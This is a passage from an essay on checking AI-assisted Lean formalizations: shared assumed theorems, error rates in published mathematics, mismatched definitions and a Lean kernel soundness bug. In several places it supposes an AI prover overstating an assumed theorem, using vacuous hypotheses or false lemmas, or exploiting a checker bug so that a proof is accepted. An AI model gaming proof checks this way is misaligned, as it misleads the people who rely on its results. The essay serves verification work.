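Daura Serrano and colleagues ruled out extra axioms, while Google DeepMind relies on them. Hypotheses are clearer for a single theorem because the reader sees them in the statement, but shared axioms have an advantage in a large collection. If a thousand papers each restated a famous theorem as a hypothesis, each restatement could introduce a mismatch like the one in the audit. With one shared version, an expert can check the statement once for all of them, and a contradiction found in any paper exposes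 a problem for the rest. However, a mistake in the shared version affects every paper that uses it until somebody notices.

The AI system may also choose how to state a result that it then assumes without proof. A system that is stuck could complete its proof by stating a megatheorem slightly more strongly than the source does, leaving out a condition that is awkward to verify. This could happen without any intention to deceive, and the risk of it is the best reason to have someone other than the prover check the wording of each megatheorem.

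Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, the project's website, acknowledges most of these limits. It describes three things as experimental and in need of human verification: whether the Lean statements match the papers, how the megatheorems are formulated, and the AI's remarks on each paper. The records that 新智元 describes are tagged to show that an AI agent has reviewed the formalization and that nobody has contacted the paper's authors.

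### Refuted results and awkward transcriptions

In 1,109 of the records, about 4% of the collection, the AI reports that it has refuted a key result of the paper. This is not an error rate because, as miho explains, the AI may have translated a statement wrongly, overlooked a condition or worked from an outdated version, and the collection includes unrefereed preprints. A refutation that uses a megatheorem would also be conditional on that megatheorem.

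Some of the objections look serious. One concerns a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* on ergodic theorems, which describe the long-run averages of a changing system. In the AI's counterexample, averages that should approach 1 keep a real part of one half. The disputed claim also appears in the published version. The AI proposed a repair for that step but found none for several other problems it raised.

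Other cases are minor. In a paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum. The AI gave a counterexample, a curve that approaches zero without reaching it, and checked it in Lean. It then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. Someone who copied one of the original theorems into Lean as a hypothesis would have had a false leaf, although the idea behind the theorem was sound.

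For literature inputs, the more telling figure may be miho's report that about 75% of the papers carry remarks about differences in wording or other small objections. If that is roughly right, few papers can go into Lean exactly as printed, and whoever states a cited theorem as a hypothesis usually has to make some choices in interpreting it. Each choice could introduce a mismatch. The LeBrun–Salamon team found one mismatch in 48 inputs, so most choices are probably right, but even a low error rate will produce many mismatches in a collection of tens of thousands of papers.

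### Where to put the leaf

An author who relies on a published theorem can choose how much of the argument to leave unchecked. In *Thakur's hypotheses on power sums of F_q[t]* (2026), the AI system AxiomProver formalized a proof of several conjectures about sums of powers of polynomials over a finite field. One lemma depends on a published theorem by Sheats. The team left this lemma out of the formalization and proved the remaining results assuming it.

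The leaf here is a lemma from the new paper. If it were false, the cause could be an error in Sheats's theorem or in the step from the theorem to the lemma. The team could instead have assumed Sheats's theorem and had AxiomProver derive the lemma in Lean. The only leaf would then have been a statement that has been in the literature for years and that readers can compare with its source.

Stating the original theorem in Lean is usually the better choice, but it may require definitions that the lemma doesn't need, and each new definition has to be checked too. Daura Serrano and colleagues sometimes chose the derived statement for this reason. That is probably reasonable if the prose step is a few lines long and the definitions would be complicated. If the derivation is long, it is better to formalize it.

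Whichever statement becomes the leaf, a reader needs a way to trace it to its source. Coretto does this for statistical theory by recording each condition that the formalization reveals, with the page or section of the source it comes from. AI models drafted the records, and humans then checked each one against the cited source, under rules fixed in advance. A condition that the source doesn't support gets its own identifier, an explicit report in the paper and, if possible, a formal example that Lean can check. These records should make a mismatch like the one in the LeBrun–Salamon audit easier to find, but checking them against the source wouldn't reveal that the source itself is false.

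Readers also need to know which inputs a proof uses. The theorem's statement shows what the claim is conditional on, as in Jin's file, but it can include hypotheses the proof doesn't use. For example, a hypothesis may remain after someone rewrites the step that needed it. If an unused hypothesis is false, that doesn't affect the result, since the author can delete it.

*KAPPA* (2026), a system of AI agents that checks proofs in statistics papers, uses a script to identify the external inputs each main theorem is conditional on. The script finds which hypotheses the proof uses and counts an external input as a condition only if one of those hypotheses mentions it. It separately lists inputs that appear only in unused hypotheses, and flags inputs registered for the theorem that the proof never reaches. The auditor confirms the result, and the final audit ends with a single line naming the conditions.

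A line like this would be useful in any conditional formalization. It gives m, the number of leaves in the union bound, so readers do not have to search thousands of lines of code for it. The error rate ε has to come from elsewhere, because no script can check whether a published theorem is true.

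## How often published results are wrong, and what happens to proofs that use them

Published theorems are usually true in the sense their authors intended. But the printed statement often leaves out a condition it needs, and a false lemma can stay in use for decades before anyone notices. Nobody has measured the error rate ε on a random sample of the literature, so every estimate of it is rough.

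### One careful reviewer

The best-known figure for errors in published mathematics papers comes from 84 reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes reviews of new papers. Bergman was one of its few reviewers who read the papers closely. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022) counted 28 reviews that reported a serious error, meaning an incorrect statement that the paper's author believed and could not easily correct. In 11 of these cases, a result of the paper was incorrect.

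A third of the papers contained a serious error, but only 13% had an incorrect result. The 13% matters more for a literature input, because the leaf is the published statement, not its proof. If a theorem is true but its published proof is wrong, a conditional formalization that assumes the theorem is unaffected. The two figures are easy to confuse. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport apologized for having said in talks that a third of papers contain incorrect theorems, when the evidence was about incorrect proofs or theorems.

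The sample is weak because Bergman reviewed papers only in ring theory, and they were not chosen at random. Lamport judged which mistakes counted as serious. He classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and counted 17 errors both times, but only by settling one borderline review so that the totals matched. Even if the 84 papers had been a random sample, finding incorrect results in 11 of them would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 22%.

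Taken literally, the 13% figure would mean that if a proof took one literature input from each of 17 such papers, there would be a 91% chance that at least one of the papers had an incorrect result. But a paper usually has several results, so the cited one may well be correct.

Lamport also found errors that had spread from one paper to another. Eight of the first 51 reviews reported an incorrect result, and two of those eight papers went wrong because they relied on incorrect results that Bergman had found in two other papers. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate. The true share could be higher than a quarter, because Bergman already knew that these two sources were wrong and may not have read the sources of the other papers.

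Counting published corrections is a poor substitute for this kind of reading. Lamport found only one earlier paper with relevant data, by Joseph Grcar, who counted published corrections and noted that few errors come to light that way. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012), a mathematician's account of trying to publish a correction, suggests that one reason is the difficulty of getting corrections published. A referee for one journal called the correction "a strange paper", and journals passed it from one to another.

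Corrections can also take years. A paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a statistical sampling method, stated a corollary as a direct consequence of a theorem, but one of the theorem's conditions fails for part of the range the corollary covers. Its authors posted a correction seven years later. The AI agents in *KAPPA*, working from the uncorrected version, found the same gap and proved in Lean exactly where the condition fails.

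*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, are among several papers that collect errors authors later corrected in their own preprints. These collections are good for testing AI readers, but they can't give an error rate because they leave out errors nobody has noticed.

An AI system could in principle read every paper. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used one to screen tens of thousands of preprints and reported error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in the history of mathematics. These figures are not reliable enough to use. Rivin doesn't report how often the system's verdicts were right, and gives the error rate in category theory as 6.1% in some places and 0% in others. He also gives the number of papers as "over 37,000" in the abstract and "over 65,000" in the conclusion, while the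 counts in the table add up to 48,996.

### What formalization has turned up

Formalization gives better evidence because Lean can confirm a counterexample to a printed statement, and it also helps distinguish wrong proofs from wrong theorems. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) describes Redhill, a formalization of a number theory paper by Hölzl, Kleine and Stephan. Tan wrote Redhill without help from language models and found many errors and omissions, but gives no total.

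The conjecture is about lists of whole numbers that add up to zero, no two of which share a prime factor. It limits how large the numbers can be relative to the product of the primes that divide them. At one point, the paper argues that 101 and 10y − 1 have no common factor because 101 is prime and 10y − 1 is larger. But a larger number can be a multiple of 101, and Tan gives a permitted value of y for which 10y − 1 is. Choosing y to be a multiple of 101 fixes this, because 10y − 1 then can't also be a multiple of 101.

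Tan also replaced arguments that were "serpentine and highly non-rigorous" and dropped two unnecessary conditions from a lemma. But the two main theorems were true, so a proof that cited them would have relied on true results, even though the published proof contained a wrong step.

In the largest sample with careful human review, the most common defect is a missing assumption. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* lists ten slips in nine of its 50 papers. In seven of those nine, AI audits found a missing assumption. Manjul Bhargava's theorem on random polynomials is false for degree 2, an inequality by Larry Guth and James Maynard may fail at the single value T = 1, and a third paper has "least" where it should have "greatest". All ten slips were easy to correct. By 2 October, outside teams using AI provers had had Lean proofs accepted for 40 of the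 50 main theorems.

Nobody has found any of the 50 theorems to be false as intended, which is good evidence that the main theorems of a leading journal are reliable. But the team started with the theorems that were easiest to state, and the *Annals* is one of the most selective journals. Even if all 50 are true, a sample of this size can't rule out an error rate of about 6%.

If someone copied Bhargava's theorem into Lean as a hypothesis and forgot to exclude degree 2, a prover could in principle derive any conclusion from it. An AI prover that accepts any route to its goal might use the theorem this way, although a human author never would.

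Standard works that specialists have read for decades also contain a few defects. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMATHEORIA*, formalized major parts of the classification of finite simple groups. Their AI agents worked from 15 sources and consulted about 1,000 pages. The team describes four defects:

- A definition in two books names the wrong subgroup in one of its conditions.
- A lemma lacks the condition that a certain number is odd, which is true where the book uses the lemma.
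- A proof has a mistake in its indexing.
- A textbook by Bertram Huppert misstates a theorem of Dickson about the subgroups of certain finite groups, with a factor in the wrong one of two divisibility conditions.

Only the first and last needed a human to resolve them. In the last, the AI prover found counterexamples to the printed theorem. The agents repaired other defects on their own. The team found those by reading the logs afterwards, so it may have missed some.

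Recent papers in applied fields look worse. *PaperFormalizer* covers three papers by its own developers. In one, on optimal transport, all 12 results passed as printed. In another, on neural causal models, 15 of the 29 results needed some revision. The pipeline proved 20 of the 29 and refuted two that could not be repaired without giving up the claim, though neither was a main result. In the third, the statistics paper on extreme conditions, five of the seven results were false as printed.

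| What people checked | Wrong or in need of revision | False beyond easy repair |
|---|---|---|
| 84 papers that Bergman reviewed | 28 papers, 11 of them with an incorrect result | Not recorded |
| 50 main theorems from the *Annals* | 9 papers | None found |
| About 1,000 pages of group theory | At least 4 places | None reported |
| 48 results in the developers' three papers | 20 results | 2 results |

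*The rows count different things, so the rates are not directly comparable.*

The largest collection, Google DeepMind's Formal Papers, doesn't establish the error rate either, because it reports refutations for about 4% of papers and an unknown number of these result from mistranslations. More error counts will probably appear soon. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalize research in economics and computation, warns that issues will turn up in many papers and that the community could be "drowning in errata".

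On this evidence, the chance that a cited main theorem is false as intended could be anywhere between a small fraction of one percent and several percent. It is probably higher for a minor lemma. This range is too wide to be of much use, because with 17 inputs, a 0.1% error rate gives a 2% chance of at least one false leaf, while a 5% error rate gives a 58% chance.

Translating a paper's statements into Lean adds its own errors, and these seem to be more common. The *Annals* team wrote its 50 statements by hand and reviewed each one, but AI audits still found mistakes in 11 of them. The repository behind *Formal Conjectures* (2026) has 3,604 formal statements and had accepted 511 fixes for mistranslations by October. *Formal Conjectures* also notes that a statement can change when one paper repeats it from another, usually through a typo, so it is safer to check a leaf against the original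 paper than against a later paper that quotes it.

### Three flaws that others relied on

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof, which is spread over hundreds of papers and books. When the project's leaders announced the proof complete in the early 1980s, the part on quasithin groups existed only as a long, unfinished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher, who had worked on the proof, recalled in a 2005 essay that he had considered the classification a theorem twenty years earlier, and that experts realized only later that a significant part was missing.

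As Nie, Zhang and colleagues recount, the gap lasted more than two decades. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later repaired another omitted case. In the meantime, mathematicians in other fields had been citing the classification as a theorem. They were lucky that the missing case contained no unknown simple group, so the leaf they relied on was true even while its proof was incomplete.

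The second flaw was in a much shorter argument. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs a human-led project to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described it in a December 2024 blog post. The project needed the theory of divided powers, which gives meaning to expressions like xⁿ/n! where division by n! is impossible. Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing the theory from a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby. The argument failed Lean's check, and Chambert-Loir traced the problem to a false lemma.

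The lemma had been in print for 59 years. Crystalline cohomology, a branch of geometry, uses the theory Roby was developing. The repair took little work, because Brian Conrad pointed out that a textbook by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus proved the same result in a different way. When Buzzard mentioned this to Ogus, Ogus replied that the textbook's appendix had several errors too, but that he thought he could fix them.

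The third history is Vladimir Voevodsky's account of his own mistakes, in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). Voevodsky won a Fields Medal in 2002 for work on motivic cohomology, which relied partly on a paper he had written in the early 1990s. While lecturing on that paper in 1999 and 2000, he discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. Since 1993, several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing the error. Voevodsky proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

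An earlier mistake lasted longer. Around 1990, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about describing shapes with algebra. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem could not be true, but could not say which step of their proof was wrong. Other researchers then stopped using the theorem, although nobody openly challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov. Voevodsky remained sure that it was correct until the autumn of 2013. This theorem was false, so its proof could not be repaired.

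The dispute with Simpson looks a lot like an unintended obfuscated argument. One side had a proof, the other had a counterexample, and for fifteen years neither could show the other where the mistake was. A formal proof of either would have settled the question. If Simpson's argument had been formalized in Lean, for example, the critics would not have needed to find the flaw in the original proof.

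### Whether use tests a theorem

Many mathematicians are not very worried by such stories. They argue that other people will have tested any important result by using it, and that most errors can be repaired. Hales (2013), who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, writes that incorrect proofs of correct statements are too abundant to catalogue. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, for example, stood for more than a decade before Percy Heawood refuted it, though the theorem turned out to be true.

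The evidence on repair mostly supports this view. The main theorems in Redhill survived, all ten slips in the *Annals* papers were easy to correct, and the LeBrun–Salamon team quickly repaired the two false inputs among its 48. *KAPPA* examined three published statistics papers that their authors had later corrected. In two, the theorem was true and only its proof needed repair, and in the third, the correction changed a false statement.

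Testing a lemma by using it is a limited defence against error, because users test its consequences and not its proof. For example, a weaker, true lemma was enough for every application of Voevodsky's false lemma, so none of those applications could have revealed that the original was false.

The old applications all remained correct, but a new proof may need the part of the lemma that is false. A conditional formalization makes this easier to see, because the author has to state exactly how much of the lemma is assumed as a hypothesis.

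"Repairable" can also mean that a weaker result replaced the original. In the statistics paper that *PaperFormalizer* examined, one lemma bounds the error of an estimate based on n observations. In a counterexample, the true error shrinks like n^(−2/15), more slowly than the printed bound, which shrinks like n^(−1/5), so with enough data the error almost always exceeds the bound. The developers replaced the bound with a weaker one and kept the main idea of their paper. Another author who had used the original rate would have to redo their calculation, and their theorem might no longer hold.

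Sometimes the repair takes years. The cryptographer Bernstein's list of flawed proofs includes one in quantum information theory that Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published in 2010. In 2022, researchers found an error in it that they wrote "puts into question a number of established results". New proofs of the main claim appeared in 2024. For those two years, any proof that relied on the claim had a leaf that was neither proved nor refuted.

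*Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) questions the common belief that mathematicians eventually find every mistake. In the nineteenth century, they accepted two proofs of the four colour theorem, and it took eleven years for someone to find the error in each. Nobody can tell from a proof's age alone whether it contains an undiscovered error.

The examples are also biased. Historians of mathematics record the errors that somebody found, and people are most likely to find errors in important results, where they also put the most effort into repairs. The high success rate of repairs among famous theorems may not apply to the rest of the literature.

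### Lemmas with no track record

Use can't be evidence that a lemma is correct if hardly anyone has used it. The blog Shape of Code points out that a complicated proof of a not very interesting result is unlikely to get the attention needed to check it thoroughly. The 84 papers Bergman reviewed are probably the closest sample to this part of the literature, since they were ordinary new papers that he reviewed before many people had built on them. If so, the relevant error rate is nearer to Lamport's 13% of papers than to the zero false theorems found in the *Annals*.

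A heavily used theory can also contain a lemma whose proof almost nobody has read, so a lemma isn't reliable just because it is cited in the proof of a famous theorem. Mathematicians wrote thousands of pages that relied on the theory around Roby's lemma, for example, but they had no reason to go back to its 1965 proof.

Readers also have less time for each paper. According to *K2-Horizon*, the preprint server arXiv received 284,486 new submissions in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, and submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 30% higher than in the same months of 2025. These figures cover all fields, not just mathematics. AI tools wrote or helped to write a growing share of the papers, and mistakes in those papers are harder to spot in a surface reading.

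AI-written main results have a good record so far. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. They relied on other people's assessments and did not reconstruct all ten proofs, and some of the follow-up work they examined had used AI.

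The record is worse inside the proofs. For example, OSVerify found mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in representation theory. OSVerify found a major error in the first draft, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three more AI reviews of the repaired proof found no errors, but OSVerify then found another one that broke the proof again.

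There is some reason to trust the main theorem of an AI-written paper, because many people have a reason to try to refute it. There is much less reason to trust a lemma from the middle of the paper, because nobody has used it before and its author's reputation doesn't indicate how carefully anyone checked it.

An AI-written lemma has one advantage over Roby's in that its proof is new and usually available in full, and the system that wrote it can often try to formalize it at once. If nobody has tried, the lemma is untested, but if a strong prover has tried and failed, the selection effect described earlier makes the lemma more likely to be false than an ordinary cited result.

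A prover that chooses its own citations can end up using false lemmas far more often than they occur in the literature. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it searches 1,000 published lemmas for one that closes a gap in its proof, and that ten of them are false as printed. Suppose also that a true lemma has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing the gap, while a false lemma has a 1 in 10 chance because it can also imply things that aren't true. The search would then find about one true lemma and one false lemma that close the gap, so about half of the usable lemmas would be false even though only 1% of those searched were.

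An author who wants to deceive could use the same search to find a false theorem published in a refereed journal and cite it accurately, instead of inventing a false lemma and hoping that nobody checks it. A reader who compared the leaf with its source would find that they match exactly.

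## What stays unchecked when every proof is formalized

Full formalization would stop an author who searches the literature for a false theorem to cite, because the author could not supply a proof that the kernel accepts. But someone would still have to confirm that the final statement and its definitions mean what they should. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, argues that this check takes far less work than checking a proof, but that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all. How much less work it takes depends on the theorem, because some statements need two lines of code and others need thousands.

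### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles because Lean only checks that it is well formed, but no proof of it will compile.

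This slip does little harm in the conclusion of a theorem, since the author will find out when the proof fails. It is much worse in a hypothesis. Like Pechersky's lemma that assumes 1 = 2, a theorem with Buzzard's line as a hypothesis is vacuous, meaning its assumptions can never be met, so it can conclude anything.

A careless repair can make the conclusion too weak instead of false:

| Conditions added to Buzzard's line | What it then says | Can someone prove it in Lean? |
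|---|---|---|
| None | Something false | No |
| a, b and c are positive | Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes, with a very long proof |
| a, b and c are positive, and c < a | Something trivial, since cⁿ is already smaller than aⁿ | Yes, in a few lines |
| a, b and c are positive, and n < 3 | Nothing, since n can't be below 3 and at least 3 | Yes, in a few lines |

The last two versions misstate the theorem, and the last is also vacuous. The kernel would accept a proof of either, so only a reader who knows what the theorem should say would catch the error.

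### The OpenAI release of October 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean formalizations of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. If the wrong sign was in a step of the reasoning, Lean's kernel would have rejected that step had the proof been formalized.

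This is weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, because the three withdrawals all come from one error. Buzzard estimates that around 45% of the papers have some Lean code, so an error that was equally likely to be in any of the papers would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without code.

Of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code, around 38 (about 13%) have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena Project post. (The 45% is a share of papers and the 290 is a count of theorems, so the two figures don't have to match.) OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete.

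One example is a paper on Lech's conjecture, an inequality in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The multiplicity of a local ring is a whole number that measures, roughly, how badly behaved a geometric object is at a point. Lech conjectured that this number can't decrease when the ring is replaced by a larger one of a suitable kind. The manuscript gives a proof for every dimension and characteristic, but the main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture itself. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive.

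The unchecked part of this proof graph is at the top, unlike in a conditional formalization. A corollary from the body of the paper is formalized, but the concluding conjecture is not. If the proof of the conjecture uses the corollary, a reader still has to check every step between them. If it doesn't, the Lean code does not directly support the conjecture.

The usual automatic checks can't detect this. OpenAI put the statement in a file for comparator, which can confirm that the code proves Corollary 5.4 but can't check the corollary against the paper's title. A person can find the problem quickly by reading the two statements side by side, which is how such cases come to light. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

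Subtler mismatches are harder to count. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven experts on formalization (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) write that many of OpenAI's informal and formal versions diverge "in subtle or significant ways", but they give no number. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done these checks systematically, though he had no reason to expect the checks to fail.

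### How much a reader has to check

Some of these checks take minutes. The release includes a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The theorem's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. A reader can be sure of the result without reading the 199 pages.

The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check this way. On 26 October, the AI company Axiom released a Lean proof of the whole theorem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of code. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 2.05 million declarations and 715 papers and books.

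The work shows how well full formalization deals with errors in cited results. The published proof had 34 noteworthy problems that the project had to resolve, besides many typographical errors and missing hypotheses. The most substantial was a flaw in the published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the Lean project proved by another route. A conditional formalization that assumed the theorem would have left the flaw uncorrected.

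The final statement is still hard to read. It places every finite simple group in one of several infinite families or among 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups, so the definitions come from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. According to the Xena Project post, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti code in more than 900 files, and around 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions.

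If each line took one minute, a specialist could read the 5,600 lines in about 93 hours, while reading all 43.1 million lines of the proof would take roughly 360 working years. Formalization therefore leaves people thousands of times less to check, but somebody still has to check it. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups.

A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in algebraic geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. It may be riskier than the classification because there is no proof to test the definitions against. An AI system that proves or refutes the Lean version will have solved the problem only if those lines are right.

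### A short statement with long definitions

The length of a formal statement is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) describes a theorem whose Lean statement fits on three lines. The theorem connects the Monster, the largest sporadic group, with the j-invariant, a function from the theory of elliptic curves. One coefficient of this function is 196,884, and the smallest space on which the Monster acts nontrivially has 196,883 dimensions. The explanation involves V♮, an infinite-dimensional algebra whose symmetry group is the Monster and whose dimensions, counted level by level, give the j-invariant minus 744.

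The Lean statement is the same claim about objects called `Vnat`, `VOA.Aut`, `MonsterGroup` and `VOA.jInvariant`. Guu writes that it looks at first like a faithful translation, then asks what each name stands for. For example, a symmetry of V♮ should leave an element called the conformal vector unchanged. If the Lean definition omitted this condition, `VOA.Aut` might describe a different group from the textbook one. The definitions are in two code repositories that Guu considers too big to inspect quickly.

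Guu also had to join the two repositories, which provides some evidence that the definitions are right. Each repository used different coordinates and bases for the Griess algebra, a 196,884-dimensional structure used to construct the Monster. Guu built a translation between the two versions and proved in Lean that it preserves the algebra's product. A typing mistake in one version would probably have made this impossible, but the proof could still succeed if both versions shared a misunderstanding. Guu warns that an isomorphism doesn't by itself show that the two objects are the intended ones.

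Guu finds a clearer gap in a related result. The developers of one of the repositories separately formalized a version of the Conway–Norton conjecture that certain functions attached to the Monster group are Hauptmoduln, a special type of function. The Lean theorem shows that each function satisfies eight analytic conditions. A textbook that accompanies the code contains a proof that these conditions are equivalent to the usual geometric definition, but nobody has formalized that proof. The Lean theorem also shows only that suitable groups exist, while Conway and Norton specified which groups.

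Every proof in the repository is formal, but the claim that the two definitions agree is an informal leaf. It isn't part of the Lean theorem, so it doesn't appear among the theorem's hypotheses or in the axiom report. A reader needs it only to translate the result back into ordinary mathematics.

### How a wrong definition gets through

A formal node can still contain a wrong definition. Lean rejects every attempted proof of a false lemma, but it accepts any well-formed definition. In Guu's toy example, a library defines `IsPrime` as "prime and greater than 3". Lean can then prove that every number satisfying `IsPrime` leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. Someone who assumes `IsPrime` means "prime" will believe this of all primes, although it is false for 2 and 3.

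Many theorems have the same form, "every X is a Y". For a theorem that is true as intended, the four possible mistakes have different effects:

| Mistake in the Lean definition | Effect on the theorem | Would trying to prove it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| X is too narrow | It says less | No |
| X is too broad | It says more and is often false | If it is false |
| Y is too narrow | It says more and is often false | If it is false |
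| Y is too broad | It says less | No |

In Guu's example, X is too narrow. In the classification, X is "finite simple group", which Mathlib defines, and Y is "on the list", which relies on Tau Ceti. If Tau Ceti described the wrong group under the name of some sporadic group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list and would be a counterexample to the Lean statement, so Axiom could not have proved that statement. This is presumably why Buzzard regards Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

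The proof is much weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra. If the Lean definition of one of the infinite families accidentally admitted other groups, the theorem would be weaker, but the proof would still work. People on the project would probably have noticed an extreme mistake, such as a family that admits every group, because the theorem would have had a very short proof, but they might have missed a small excess.

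The best protection against a definition that is too broad is to prove consequences that the real object should have. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, does this for eight infinite families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups. Höhn constructs each group from something concrete, such as a code or a lattice, then proves in Lean how many elements it has and that it is simple. Two of the families contain different groups of equal size, so Höhn also counts certain classes of elements to tell them apart. To check Axiom's statement against this work, somebody would have to prove that Höhn's groups and Tau Ceti's are the same.

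Proved examples help more when a definition may be too narrow. Anyone who tried to prove that 2 satisfies the toy `IsPrime` would discover the problem immediately. The LeBrun–Salamon team plans to construct the known examples of its manifolds in Lean for the same reason.

A deceptive author can plan for these tests. A definition of "prime" that leaves out one 600-digit prime would pass every example anyone is likely to try. But the definition has to include the exception somewhere, and a careful reader can see it there. A wrong definition is therefore easier to detect than the false leaf in the RSA-2048 argument, which no reader can recognize.

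Working out the effect of a strange definition can be as hard as factoring. For example, Lean can prove that every prime factor of RSA-2048 below some number X is odd. This theorem is vacuous if no such factor exists, and for a suitable X nobody knows whether one does. But a reader who expected a theorem about all primes can reject it without knowing this, because they can see that the definition of "prime" is not the ordinary one.

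Readers therefore miss a wrong definition mainly because there is so much to read. The exception is a definition in an unfamiliar form, like the eight conditions in the Moonshine code, because a reader needs a theorem to see that it is equivalent to the usual one.

### Libraries that people have reviewed

A reader checking a formal statement has less to read if it uses definitions that experts have already reviewed. The main source of these is Mathlib, which has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The theorems provide a further check, since many depend on each widely used definition, and a wrong definition would probably have made some of them impossible to prove.

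Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization uses this division of labour. People carefully review each new problem, which should need mostly existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of additional setup. Comparator then checks the solutions automatically. Lean's instructions for comparator state that everything the statement file imports is assumed to be trustworthy, so the check depends on the review. If an imported library contains a wrong definition, comparator will use it for both the statement and the proof and find no difference.

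AI-generated libraries are growing faster than people can review them. As a result, people build on definitions whose meaning nobody has checked, which Guu calls semantic debt. Tags that link formal statements to their sources can make review easier. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line library in which every declaration links to the matching passage of a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry. A reader who doubts a definition can find the original at once, but the link doesn't show that anyone has compared the definition with the passage.

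Even a complete review covers only one version of a library, because an update can change what a definition means while everything still compiles. Guu concludes that users will have to trust maintainers who know the mathematics well enough to judge each change. Software users already trust maintainers this way, and journal readers place similar trust in editors.

### Trust in the checker

All of this assumes that the kernel accepts only valid proofs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. The file contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, which let the file exploit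 a bug that could be used to prove anything. Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

An honest author would be very unlikely to run into this bug. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary code before it reaches the kernel, would have caught the malformed definition, so the proof had to bypass the front end. The bug matters mainly if a person, or an AI system under pressure to produce a proof, looks for such a gap. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked to.

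The usual defence is to run the proof through a second checker written by other people. That failed here because the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but that version had an unrelated bug, which was already gone from the current one. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for this part is ported from the kernel's. As with AI reviewers, a second checker is most useful when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

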